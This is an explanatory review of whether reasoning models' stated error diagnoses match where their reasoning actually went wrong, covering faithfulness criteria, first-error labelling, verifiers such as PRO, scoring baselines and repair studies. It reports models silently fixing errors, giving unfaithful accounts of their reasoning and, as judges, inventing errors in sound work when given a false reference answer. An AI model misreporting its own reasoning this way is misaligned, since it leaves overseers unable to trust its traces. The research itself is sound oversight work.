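# Whether a reasoning model's stated error diagnoses match what went wrong

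## What a model claims when it says it made a mistake

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. It often corrects itself along the way by writing something like "wait, I made a mistake", naming a step, and calculating again. Such a passage is a self-diagnosis, a statement that there was an error, usually with where or what it was. The named step may be the faulty one, but the fault may also be elsewhere, or there may be no fault at all, and the answer may or may not change afterwards. People who debug or supervise a model by reading its working need to know how far they can rely on these passages.

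### Traces, steps and the word "wait"

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Much of the literature calls it a chain of thought. Special markers separate the trace from the final reply. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes the trace as usually a series of chunks, each with its own provisional answer, joined by words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively". Models often continue after the first provisional answer to verify it or try another approach.

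Error analysis requires splitting the trace into smaller units, called steps. Each step makes one move, such as a single calculation, so that a reader can judge it right or wrong given what came before. Researchers split traces at line breaks or sentence ends, or they get the model to help. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models to number their steps so that a program could separate them. Two people who split a trace in different places can disagree about which step a model has blamed.

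*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models and found that models mostly pick it up from training text, before reinforcement learning begins. The best-known account instead credits reinforcement learning, which in this setting rewards a model for correct final answers. During the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent, and reports of an "aha moment" followed. But in 17 of 18 runs where reinforcement learning started from a base model that did not use "wait", the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Across the 18 runs, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. By contrast, 13 of 14 models started using the word after fine-tuning on existing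 reasoning traces.

Reinforcement learning can increase or eliminate a model's inherited use of "wait". In the open model OLMo-3, the rate rose from about 5 to about 12.7 per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to open sentences with "Wait" and then applied their own reinforcement-learning recipe. Afterward, the word did not appear in three million tokens of output, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A model can evidently get much better at mathematics while losing the vocabulary of self-correction. However, their evidence on where the word comes from is observational, and they counted uses of the word, not acts of reconsidering.

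A model can still use an inherited word in response to errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 pairs of half-finished solutions, identical except that one contained a wrong arithmetic result, and checked whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, it did so for 73.7% of the faulty beginnings and 25.4% of the clean ones, compared with 47.1% and 19.9% for the base model. The word is therefore some evidence of an error, but how much depends on how common errors are. If one beginning in twenty contained an error, only about 13% of the trained model's "waits" would follow one at these rates.

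A model that writes "wait" is not always claiming that it made a mistake. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found "wait" to be the most common marker of self-reflection in the DeepSeek-R1 models, and listed it alongside "let me double-check" and "I might have made a mistake". Only the last phrase mentions an error. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) searched an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 for internal features that make the word more or less likely. Different features led the model to start again from the beginning, recall a fact, express uncertainty or check a result. Because "wait" alone is compatible with all of these, it counts as a self-diagnosis only if the model goes on to say that something was wrong.

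### Four claims in one remark

Take a small word problem. A shop has twelve boxes of 8 pens each, throws out 15 broken pens and packs the rest in sets of 9. It starts with 96 pens, keeps 81 and fills 9 sets. Suppose a model writes this instead:

1. 12 × 8 = 98, so there are 98 pens.
2. 98 − 15 = 83, so 83 pens remain.
3. 83 ÷ 9 = 9.22, so there are 9.22 sets.

The multiplication is the error origin, the earliest step that introduces the mistake, and the division is the error exposure, where the consequence becomes visible as a fraction of a set. If the model now writes "Wait, I multiplied wrongly, 12 × 8 is 96", it commits itself to four claims:

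- **Existence:** the trace contains an error.
- **Location:** the error is in the multiplication.
- **Kind:** it is a slip of arithmetic, as opposed to, say, a misreading of the question.
- **Repair:** putting 96 in place of 98, and carrying the change through, will set things right.

Many remarks make only some of these claims. "That can't be right" asserts that an error exists and leaves the rest open.

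A model's claim about where it went wrong can be ambiguous. "I got the subtraction wrong" could mean that the number 83 is wrong, which is true, or that the model subtracted badly, which is false, because 98 − 15 is 83. Asking for the error origin removes this ambiguity. If a real error exists and the model blames any step other than its origin, that is a mislocated diagnosis.

A reader cannot always check a model's claim about what kind of error it made. Suppose a model writes that 12 × 8 is 98, then says it mixed up 12 × 8 with 14 × 7. The explanation is plausible because 14 × 7 is 98, but the trace shows only the wrong result, not the computation that produced it.

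### Six ways the pen trace can continue

| Case | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right step blamed, error repaired | "Wait, I got the multiplication wrong. 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 − 15 = 81, and 81 ÷ 9 = 9." | 9 |
| Subtraction blamed, everything recalculated | "Wait, I got the subtraction wrong. From the top: 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 81, 81 ÷ 9 = 9." | 9 |
| Subtraction blamed, nothing changed | "Wait, I got the subtraction wrong. 98 − 15 = 83. Yes, 83, so 9.22 sets." | 9.22 |
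| Division blamed, answer rounded | "Wait, I got the division wrong. Sets come whole, so the answer is 9." | 9 |
| Silent correction | "So the shop can pack (96 − 15) ÷ 9 = 9 sets." | 9 |
| Phantom error, after a correct trace (96, 81, 9) | "Wait, I got the multiplication wrong. 12 × 8 = 96, so 81 pens and 9 sets." | 9 |

Five of the six end with 9. Anyone who grades by the final answer will pass the model that rounds 9.22 down, although its working still contains the wrong numbers 98 and 83. Rounding down is sensible, since 83 pens fill 9 sets with 2 left over, but it gives the correct answer here only by luck. If the shop had thrown out 17 pens, the correct count would be 79 pens and 8 full sets, while the same slip would give 81 pens and exactly 9 sets, with no fraction to suggest an error.

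The two continuations that blame the subtraction open with the same sentence, and both are wrong about where the error is. They differ in how much the model recalculates. In one, it starts over and replaces 98 without mentioning the change. In the other, it redoes only the subtraction, which was already correct, finds no mistake, and in effect withdraws its claim that there was an error. Recalculating everything produces correct working, but this does not show that the model was tracking the error, in the sense that it would have responded differently if the error had been absent or elsewhere. The model might start over whenever an answer looks odd.

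A phantom error is one the model announces when the trace contains no error. The existence claim is false, so the location claim cannot be correct either. The phantom error in the pen example is harmless, but one that led the model to "repair" a sound step would do damage.

In a silent correction, the model makes an error and then reaches the right result without mentioning the error, so it makes none of the four claims. Arcuschin and colleagues call this a "restoration error" and report an example from GPT-4o, which was solving a problem about a man who has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. It wrote y = 2 × y for the bananas in the basket, then two steps later used y = 2 × 70 = 140 without comment. Its final answer, 310, was correct.

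It is unclear how common this is. Arcuschin and colleagues ran an automated check on the correct solutions that five non-reasoning models from 2024 gave to mathematics and physics questions. It flagged between 0% and 2.14% of them, depending on the model and the question set. The researchers reported this as a negative result, since the models had probably seen the questions in training and could have recalled the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that has since been revised, cites the same work for its claim that such errors "appear frequently" in multi-step mathematics, but these counts do not support that claim. The counts also do not establish the rate for reasoning models, whose longer traces leave more room for a number to change unannounced.

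Acknowledged and unacknowledged recoveries may also rely on different mechanisms inside the model. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, found that models recover more often when an error is obvious or when the context holds more evidence for the right answer. These factors had diverging effects on faithful recoveries and on unfaithful ones, in which the model reaches the correct answer despite invalid reasoning text. The researchers took this divergence as a sign of distinct mechanisms.

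### Accurate is not the same as faithful

Diagnostic accuracy means that the stated diagnosis matches the error in the text. In the pens example, anyone with the trace and a calculator can check this. Diagnostic faithfulness means that the stated diagnosis matches what made the model revise, which is a fact about the model's internal computation. A diagnosis can have either property without the other.

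Suppose the model correctly identifies the multiplication as its error and fixes it. It may still have started revising because 9.22 conflicted with an answer of 9 that it remembered from training, and only then looked for the error. Now suppose the model wrongly blames the subtraction and recalculates everything. If its internal state marked the subtraction as doubtful and that doubt triggered the recalculation, its statement gives the true cause of the revision despite being wrong about the mathematics. The same sentence could therefore be faithful in one run and unfaithful in another, and the wording alone can't show which. Finding out requires causal tests that alter the diagnosis or the error and check whether the revision changes too.

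Barez and colleagues set out general requirements for a trace to count as a faithful explanation of a model's answer, and these also apply to self-diagnoses. *Causal relevance* means that the stated step affects the answer, so a step fails this test if the model gives the same answer after someone replaces it with its negation. In the pen trace, an experimenter could replace "I got the subtraction wrong" with "I got the division wrong"; if the model recalculates from the start either way, naming the subtraction had no influence on the repair. *Causal dependence* means that the answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else. In their example, a triangle's sides are 5, 12 and 13, which add up to 30. Given a false hint that the sum is 32, a model may write 32 and never mention the hint.

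*Completeness* means that the text includes every factor critical to the result, though it need not describe every internal computation. A diagnosis that mentions only the multiplication would be incomplete if the odd-looking 9.22 prompted the model to look back. *Soundness* means that the reasoning is correct by the standards of its field, which is arithmetic in the pens example.

Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a faithful trace must be sound. They write that soundness is not strictly needed, since a model can reason wrongly and a faithful trace would then contain the wrong reasoning, but in the next paragraph they call all the criteria jointly necessary. The first statement suits self-diagnoses better. A model may wrongly suspect a particular mistake and truthfully report that suspicion, and requiring soundness would make the report count as unfaithful. Soundness therefore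 belongs with diagnostic accuracy, while relevance, dependence and completeness bear on faithfulness.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to tests that call a trace unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that influenced the answer. They argue that turning computation spread across a network into a linear story involves compression, and that a compressed account can be faithful without being complete. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The objection is especially relevant to self-diagnosis, because a remark as short as "wait, the subtraction" leaves out nearly everything that happened in the model. If omission alone made an account unfaithful, hardly any self-diagnosis could be faithful.

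Arcuschin and colleagues describe their measurements as tests of *behavioural* faithfulness, meaning whether a model's visible reasoning and answers stay consistent across matched prompts. They consider this consistency necessary for faithfulness to the model's internal computation, but not enough to establish it.

### Whose traces researchers can read

Checking a self-diagnosis in any of these ways requires the trace, which the major laboratories do not show for their hosted models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, developer documentation covering models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but on recent models the field is empty by default. According to *Reasoning models*, a guide written around GPT-5.5, OpenAI also offers optional summaries and withholds the raw reasoning. Google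 provides "thought summaries" of its Gemini models' raw thoughts. OpenAI does make the full trace available for its open-weight model family, gpt-oss. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the trace and adds that the company's hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

A summary of the model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text. It might mention that the model corrected an arithmetic error but omit the step to which the model attributed the error. A silent correction could disappear altogether, because if the reasoning gives 98 and then 96, the summary may include only 96.

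To plant an error, researchers must also edit the trace and let the model continue from the altered text, but Anthropic notes that its interface ignores any text a developer writes into an omitted thinking block. To look for internal signs of an error, they must record activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, which requires access to the model's weights.

All of this can be done with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so most of the evidence comes from families such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and OLMo. Many of the models in these experiments are small by commercial standards. Kou and colleagues compared reinforcement-learning runs on models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on English mathematics, and they list training at the scale of the leading systems as untested. For now, the developers of hosted models are best placed to determine whether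 those models diagnose their errors any better.

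## Establishing where the reasoning actually went wrong

Checking a model's self-diagnosis requires knowing which step actually contains the error. A calculator is enough to find it in the pen trace. In a long physics derivation, experts often disagree about where the error is, and researchers who need thousands of labels usually have another language model produce them. Mistakes in those labels carry over into any estimate of how often models misidentify the faulty step.

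### First-error labels

Researchers were labelling individual steps before reasoning models became common. PRM800K (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) provided step-by-step judgements of mathematical solutions for training process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just its final answer. In ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a verifier reads a problem and a solution and returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. Its answer is checked against human labels. DeltaBench (He and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar task on long chains of thought. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites both benchmarks as evidence that finding the earliest error remains difficult even for strong verifiers.

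It can be hard to decide whether a later step that inherits a mistake, like the subtraction in the pen trace, counts as another error. Labelling only the first error avoids that decision. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) give a related reason in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They labelled the first false step in 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems, because judging which error did the most damage is less reliable. In the example they gave annotators, a problem says that a body falls from height R, but the solution writes 2R at step 2. That step gets the label, even though a separate mistake about relative displacement at step 7 determines the final number.

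This convention suits a verifier but can mislead anyone scoring self-diagnoses. Suppose the model that solved this problem wrote at step 9, "Wait, I used the wrong displacement in step 7." The remark is true, but a scorer who has only the label "step 2" would count it as mislocated. A trace with several errors needs a label for each, and the scorer has to compare a remark with the errors that come before it.

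### When there is no single position

Even when a trace contains only one mistake, the mistake's recorded position depends on how the annotator divides the trace into steps. If steps 1 and 2 of the pen trace formed a single step ("12 × 8 = 98, less 15 leaves 83"), a model that wrongly blamed the subtraction would still have named the right step. In their survey of reasoning errors, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) note more generally that merging a correct operation with a faulty one widens the reported location of the error without any change in the model's behavior.

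Errors can also spread to later steps. In one trace that Yu and colleagues analyse, the model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1, and uses the wrong value in later products. The researchers record the original error separately from its reuse, and they count a later step as reuse only if it relies on the error. They also allow "unknown" as the result of a check. If an annotator can't tell whether step 3 is correct but finds a definite mistake in step 6, step 6 is the first confirmed error, though step 3 may contain an earlier one.

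Repaired and abandoned mistakes are harder to label, because reasonable annotators can treat them in opposite ways. Yeadon and colleagues do not penalise a solution for trying an approach and dropping it, but they count a false statement made during the attempt as an error, even if the model later corrects it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instructed their automated labeller to leave out any step that the model had explicitly corrected. That makes sense for their purpose, which was to find out why answers failed. A study of self-correction would lose most of its relevant material under this rule, because the corrected errors would not be labelled.

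The choice of rule can change what a headline number means. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions with a correct final answer and an error in the reasoning, about one in ten. They sorted these errors by their role in the solution. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were corrected before the conclusion, seven were in side claims that the question had not asked about, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the requested result. Only two solutions had a substantive failure in the argument supporting the answer. One of these answered a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is added. The model argued that an amplitude decreases and answered "down", which was correct only because the frequency also falls.

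So the label "correct answer, flawed reasoning" mostly identified flaws that the answer did not depend on. Two cases are too few to estimate how common serious flaws are, and author adjudication determined the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

Agreement between annotators suggests how well defined an error's position is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a difference of one step was allowed. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models, debating each other, labelled all of them. When the physicists and the models both marked a step, it was the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which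 label.

Yu and colleagues report much better agreement, with two members of a laboratory giving the same first-error location in 41 of 48 cases. But both worked from a fixed division into steps, and the 41 include cases where neither found an error. Their cases were also different, so the gap cannot be attributed to the annotators alone.

Long traces with many revisions are probably harder to check. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary study in which four of nine experienced users had trouble connecting premises to conclusions where the reasoning branched or corrected itself, which is where self-diagnoses occur.

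### Checking a step against what follows

A verifier usually reads a trace from the beginning and stops at the first step that looks wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that this tends to find where an error becomes visible and miss where it began. In one of their examples, a medical trace about a boy with type 1 diabetes makes an unsupported causal claim at step 2, continues plausibly through steps 3 and 4, and refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells" at step 5. Beta cells produce insulin, not furosemide, which is a diuretic. A verifier that only read forwards identified step 5 as the error.

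Their remedy is to check each step in two directions. The *incoming* check tests whether the problem and the steps accepted so far support this step. The *outgoing* check tests whether this step is a valid basis for the next one. A step that passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one goes into the *mismatch set*, which means something is wrong with how the reasoning continues from it.

On the pen trace, the result depends on the quality of the incoming check. A verifier that redoes every calculation rejects 12 × 8 = 98 and finds the origin at step 1. If the verifier only skims and accepts 98 as plausible, step 2 is correct given that number, and the problem first shows at step 3, which gives 9.22 sets of pens when the answer should be a whole number. A forward verifier then reports step 3, two steps late. If the outgoing check detects that 83 pens don't divide into a whole number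 of sets, step 2 enters the mismatch set and the verifier reports step 2 instead, which is still one step after the origin.

Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about these alarms. First, adding the outgoing check never makes the earliest alarm later, and in some traces makes it earlier. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the verifier now takes the earliest position from a larger set of candidates. Second, no rule based on incoming checks alone can always find this earliest alarm. The proof uses two traces in which every step passes the incoming check. The link from the first step to the second is broken in one trace, while all links hold in the other. A rule that uses only the incoming results must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong on at least one.

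Both theorems concern the first alarm, not the origin of the error. An earlier alarm can also be a false one, for instance when a step depends on a premise from further back and not on the step just before it. If "support" meant strict logical entailment, a trace that passed every incoming check could not contain an error. The outgoing check is useful because real verifiers accept steps that are merely plausible.

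For this reason their method, called PRO, uses the alarm only as a starting point. Where the two checks disagree, it splits the pair of steps into smaller units and re-examines them. It then lists at most five candidate origins, always including the step that raised the alarm, rewrites each one and checks whether the new version fits the steps around it. A language model makes the final choice from this evidence. As described, the rewriting test has a weakness in the pens example. Replacing 98 with 96 in step 1 is the right repair, but the original step 2 still starts from 98, so the two steps clash. For PRO to pick step 1, the language model would have to discount that clash in its final ranking, or someone would have to carry the correction into step 2.

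Wang and colleagues tested PRO on 400 ProcessBench traces of school-level word problems, using four language models as verifiers, and compared it with a forward-only method called GoV. Their main measure is the harmonic mean of how often a method finds the exact first error in a faulty trace and how often it passes a clean one. Calculated from their published rates and averaged over the four models, this score is about 82.5 for PRO and 81.8 for GoV, a very small difference. With one model, Qwen2.5-72B, PRO located more errors than GoV (76.8% against 71.0%) but passed fewer clean traces (90.7% against 97.4%).

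PRO's advantage is larger where an error can affect more later steps. On medical traces, half of which contained a mistake inserted at a known step, PRO found the exact step in 27% to 42% of faulty traces, depending on the model, and GoV in 12% to 34%. PRO again rejected more clean traces than GoV with all four models. On an arithmetic task of adjustable length, PRO was slightly behind on the shortest problems (98.4 against 99.4) and well ahead on the longest (56.5 against 46.6). Both methods got much worse as the problems got longer, which is discouraging for labeling the traces of reasoning models.

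Not every part of PRO helps by itself. With the smaller Qwen model, the full method located 68.1% of errors, and a version without any of the three additions located 56.3%. Removing only the final ranking gave 44.9%, which is worse than removing all three. Looking ahead for signs of an error evidently helps little, and may do harm, unless something then traces those signs back to the error.

### How far to trust a model as judge

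In some domains a program can find the first error without relying on judgement. Li and colleagues trained models on an artificial search problem in which each line of the trace records a move, such as reaching a new state or returning to a known one. A program replays the moves and stops at the first illegal line. It found 5,318 first errors in 24,000 responses. In about two thirds of these errors, the model had applied the right rule but confused a new state with one it had already visited. A program can't check mathematics written in prose this way, so most studies use a language model as the judge.

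*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tests whether models' stated confidence drops when they make a mistake, and it has the best-documented recent judge for locating errors. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, received each problem with a reference solution and the correct answer. Theron first ran it on 200 ProcessBench traces, half of them faulty. It identified the exact step of the first error in 85 of the 100 faulty traces, came within one step in 94, and found no error in 97 of the 100 correct ones. Theron then labelled 30 of the study's own traces by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and chose the same step as the judge in 28.

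These figures are good, but they still limit what anyone can measure. A model that always identified the true origin of the error would agree with a judge of this quality in only about 85 cases out of 100. The judge's errors in the other 15 may not be random. If the judge and the model both tend to pick the step where the error becomes visible, they can agree and both be wrong.

The hand check also covered a favourable sample, since all 30 traces had wrong final answers and came from two of the four models in the study. But 231 of the 2,017 errors Theron analysed were in traces with correct final answers, where the answer could not help the judge.

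Yeadon and colleagues measured how much a judge relies on the answer. They asked eight models to find errors in their physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. Where the final answer was wrong, the share of faulty solutions that the models flagged rose by 30 percentage points once they had the reference answer. Detection showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that had a correct final answer but a reasoning error. The share flagged in that group fell by 8 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3.

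They then left the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the models a false "known correct" answer. When this answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the rate at which the models flagged these faulty solutions was 66 points lower than with the true answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, the rate was 58 points higher. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the models placed the supposed error at a reasoning step before the conclusion. A model may therefore report a specific error in sound reasoning when the reference answer implies that there is one. Reference answers are not reliable enough to rule this out. Of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had an answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

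Even a correct reference answer affects where judges place the error. Judges given one flagged a step after the first error in 35% of faulty solutions, compared with 21% without it. This is consistent with judges working backwards from the conclusion and stopping too soon, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

In the audit by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra marked 3,197 errors in failed answers to difficult science and general questions, this time without seeing the reference answers. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed 48 of them, with no human involved, and confirmed that 42 of the marked passages contained a genuine error. Astra was instructed to mark downstream errors as well as original ones, so this result measures how often it marked a genuine error, not how often it found where the reasoning first went wrong.

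A judge used to score self-diagnoses needs testing on traces like those under study, including ones with correct answers and repaired errors. Researchers should also compare its verdicts with the judgments of people who have not seen them. Planting errors in the traces avoids part of the problem because researchers already know where those errors are.

### Scoring the announcements

Once the error positions are known, scoring requires four counts. Suppose the model announces an error N times, and R of those announcements come after a real error in the text. In E of those R cases, the model names the step where the error began, and in W of them it names a step at most one away from that origin.

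- Precision of announcements = R / N. The remainder are phantom errors.
- Exact localization = E / R.
- Within-one-step localization = W / R.

If the model announces an error without naming a step, that counts as a miss in the last two figures. All of these figures exclude errors the model never announces, so a model can have high precision and still overlook most of its mistakes.

A localization score is hard to interpret without knowing how well guessing would do. If k steps precede an announcement, picking one at random finds the origin with probability 1/k, and the random baseline is the average of 1/k over all R cases. A second baseline always blames the last step before the announcement. It requires no search, and it does well when models tend to announce an error immediately after making it. *Lift* is the score minus the baseline, in percentage points.

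The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. A model announces an error 200 times, and 150 of those announcements follow a real error, so precision is 75%. Five steps precede the announcement in 100 of the 150 cases, and ten precede it in the other 50. Picking one of these steps at random would find the error's origin (100 × 1/5 + 50 × 1/10) / 150, or 16.7%, of the time. The origin is the latest step in 60 cases and the step before it in another 30. Always blaming the latest step would therefore be exactly right in 40% of cases and within one step in 60%. The model names the exact origin in 75 cases (50%) and comes within one step in 105 (70%).

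The random baseline for guesses within one step of the origin depends on the origin's position. An origin at either end of the available steps leaves two acceptable guesses, and one anywhere else leaves three. Suppose that the origin is at an end in 60 of the short cases and 20 of the long ones. The baseline is then (60 × 2/5 + 40 × 3/5 + 20 × 2/10 + 30 × 3/10) / 150, or 40.7%.

| Invented data | Model | Random step | Latest step | Lift over random | Lift over latest |
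|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 50.0% | 16.7% | 40.0% | 33.3 points | 10.0 points |
| Within one step | 70.0% | 40.7% | 60.0% | 29.3 points | 10.0 points |

The rise from 50% to 70% doesn't show that many of the model's misses were near misses, because the random baseline rises by even more, from 16.7% to 40.7%. Yeadon and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When their eight judges worked without the answer, allowing an error of one step raised the average score by 11 points and the random baseline by 14. To correct for this, they subtract the baseline from the score and divide the result by the difference between a perfect score and the baseline, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. On that scale, the judges scored 0.20 with or without the one-step allowance.

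For exact-step matches in the invented data, the same correction gives 0.40 relative to random guessing but only 0.17 relative to the latest-step baseline. Label errors could explain much of a lift as small as ten points.

It helps to score the cases in which the latest step was the origin separately from the rest. Suppose the model was right in 54 of those 60 cases and in 21 of the other 90. It would then find the origin half the time overall, but when the error came before the latest step, it would be right only 23.3% of the time, little better than the 16.1% expected from random guessing.

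## Detecting, locating and repairing an error as separate abilities

A good localization score shows that a model identified the faulty step, but not that identifying it contributed to the repair. A model that writes "wait, 12 × 8 is 96, not 98" seems to detect, locate and repair an error all at once, but experimenters can separate these abilities by doing part of the work themselves. For instance, they can tell the model where the mistake is and ask only for the fix. In such tests, models have repaired errors that they could not find, and have corrected answers that they called right when asked.

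### Repairing a mistake without finding it

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had PaLM 2, a large Google model of the time, solve five kinds of problem: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and completing sequences of brackets. They chose these tasks because mistakes in them are unambiguous. The dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 traces, each labelled with its first error or as error-free. For four of the tasks, at least three people read every trace and agreed almost perfectly. For the bracket task, a program did most of the labelling.

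Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% of traces right, compared with 24.7% for PaLM 2 and 14.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Models generally caught more mistakes when asked about each step in turn than when asked about the whole trace at once, but they also reported more mistakes in traces that had none. Results varied widely by task. When GPT-4 reasoned about every step before judging it, it scored 90.7% on the shuffled objects and 10.3% on logical deduction.

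To test repair alone, Tyen and colleagues cut PaLM 2's own faulty traces just before the first mistaken step. PaLM 2 then wrote that step again, with up to eight tries at producing a different one, and finished the solution. The researchers didn't tell the model about the error and used its known position only to decide where to cut. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with cuts at random steps.

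| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers corrected, cut at the mistake | Wrong answers corrected, random cut | Right answers lost, cut at the mistake | Right answers lost, random cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
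| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Using the mistake's true position clearly helped, but cutting at a random position still produced about half as many repairs in four of the five tasks. A random cut sometimes lands on the mistake, and one that lands earlier also removes it, along with some correct work. Even with the true position, most wrong answers stayed wrong. Some right answers also became wrong, which matters more for a model that is already accurate. By the researchers' calculation, a model that solved 99% of the shuffled-object problems would drop to 92.8% under this procedure.

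"Can correct them" therefore means only that PaLM 2 could sometimes finish a problem when given correct first steps, which takes no ability beyond the one it already used to solve problems.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that whether a model could solve a problem had little to do with whether it could locate the error in someone else's attempt. They showed six models a full reference solution next to the faulty one, and the models still often failed to name the first wrong step, so being unable to solve the problems does not explain their failures. With the reference solution, the best model's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 64.1% on school-level problems and from 42.5% to 49.7% on harder ones. Random guessing would have given 18.3% and 9.5%. Because a reference solution often takes a different route from the faulty one, the researchers also had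 each model correct the faulty solution while keeping its method, which brought the best scores to 64.8% and 51.1%.

On the school-level set, the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving mathematics problems, fell from 45.0% without help to 30.4% with the reference solution and 19.1% with its own rewritten version. Its rewrites often kept the original mistake and added false steps later so that the last line matched the reference. Yet in the example that Srivatsa and colleagues examine, the model got the faulty step right when it solved the problem by itself. The models also tended to place misreadings of the question later than they occurred, closer to where their consequences show.

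These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their low scores reflect that. Claude Opus 5.5, the judge in Theron's study, did much better when given a reference solution. But the separation between solving problems and locating errors doesn't depend on low scores, and the Qwen case shows how much the two abilities can differ within one model.

### Correcting errors that the model does not detect

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection and correction on the same errors. Three older models, DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, each answered 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They got 346 answers wrong in total. Li then returned each wrong solution to the model that wrote it, under four separate conditions. In the first, the model only had to judge whether the solution was correct. In the second, it had to check each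 step and correct any errors. The third added a hint about the error's position, and the fourth allowed up to three rounds of verifying and solving again.

| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected, no hint | Corrected, own hint | Corrected, up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) | 6 (20.0%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) | 114 (67.9%) |
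| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) | 90 (60.8%) |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 errors but detected only 15, so at least 28 of its corrections were to solutions it had judged correct under the detection prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the opposite pattern, leaving at least 92 of the errors it detected uncorrected. The prompts differ, and a model may scrutinize a solution more closely when told to check each step than when asked for a verdict. Still, a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that models first detect an error and then correct it.

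The detection rates are limited evidence of which model detects errors better, because Li tested only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Without a false-alarm rate, it is unclear whether GPT-3.5-Turbo was better at recognising errors than Claude 3 Haiku or just more likely to call any solution wrong.

The hints came from each model's own attempt to locate its error. They cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's corrections from 45 to 26 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 43 to 19. Li states in the abstract that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, a sample far too small to establish whether the hints helped or hurt. Li doesn't report how often the hints named the right step. The models may have followed wrong hints, or they may have received correct ones and stayed too close to their original approach. Li mentions both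 possibilities, but the data can't distinguish between them.

Li also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, in setup or logic, that resist correction. Li supports this with a breakdown of error types, in which 62% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors are calculation errors, against 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. But the models classified their own errors, and nobody checked the classifications. The hypothesis therefore depends on self-diagnosis, whose accuracy is in doubt, and on a correction rate for the strongest model that comes from five successes.

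### When the model's own location helps

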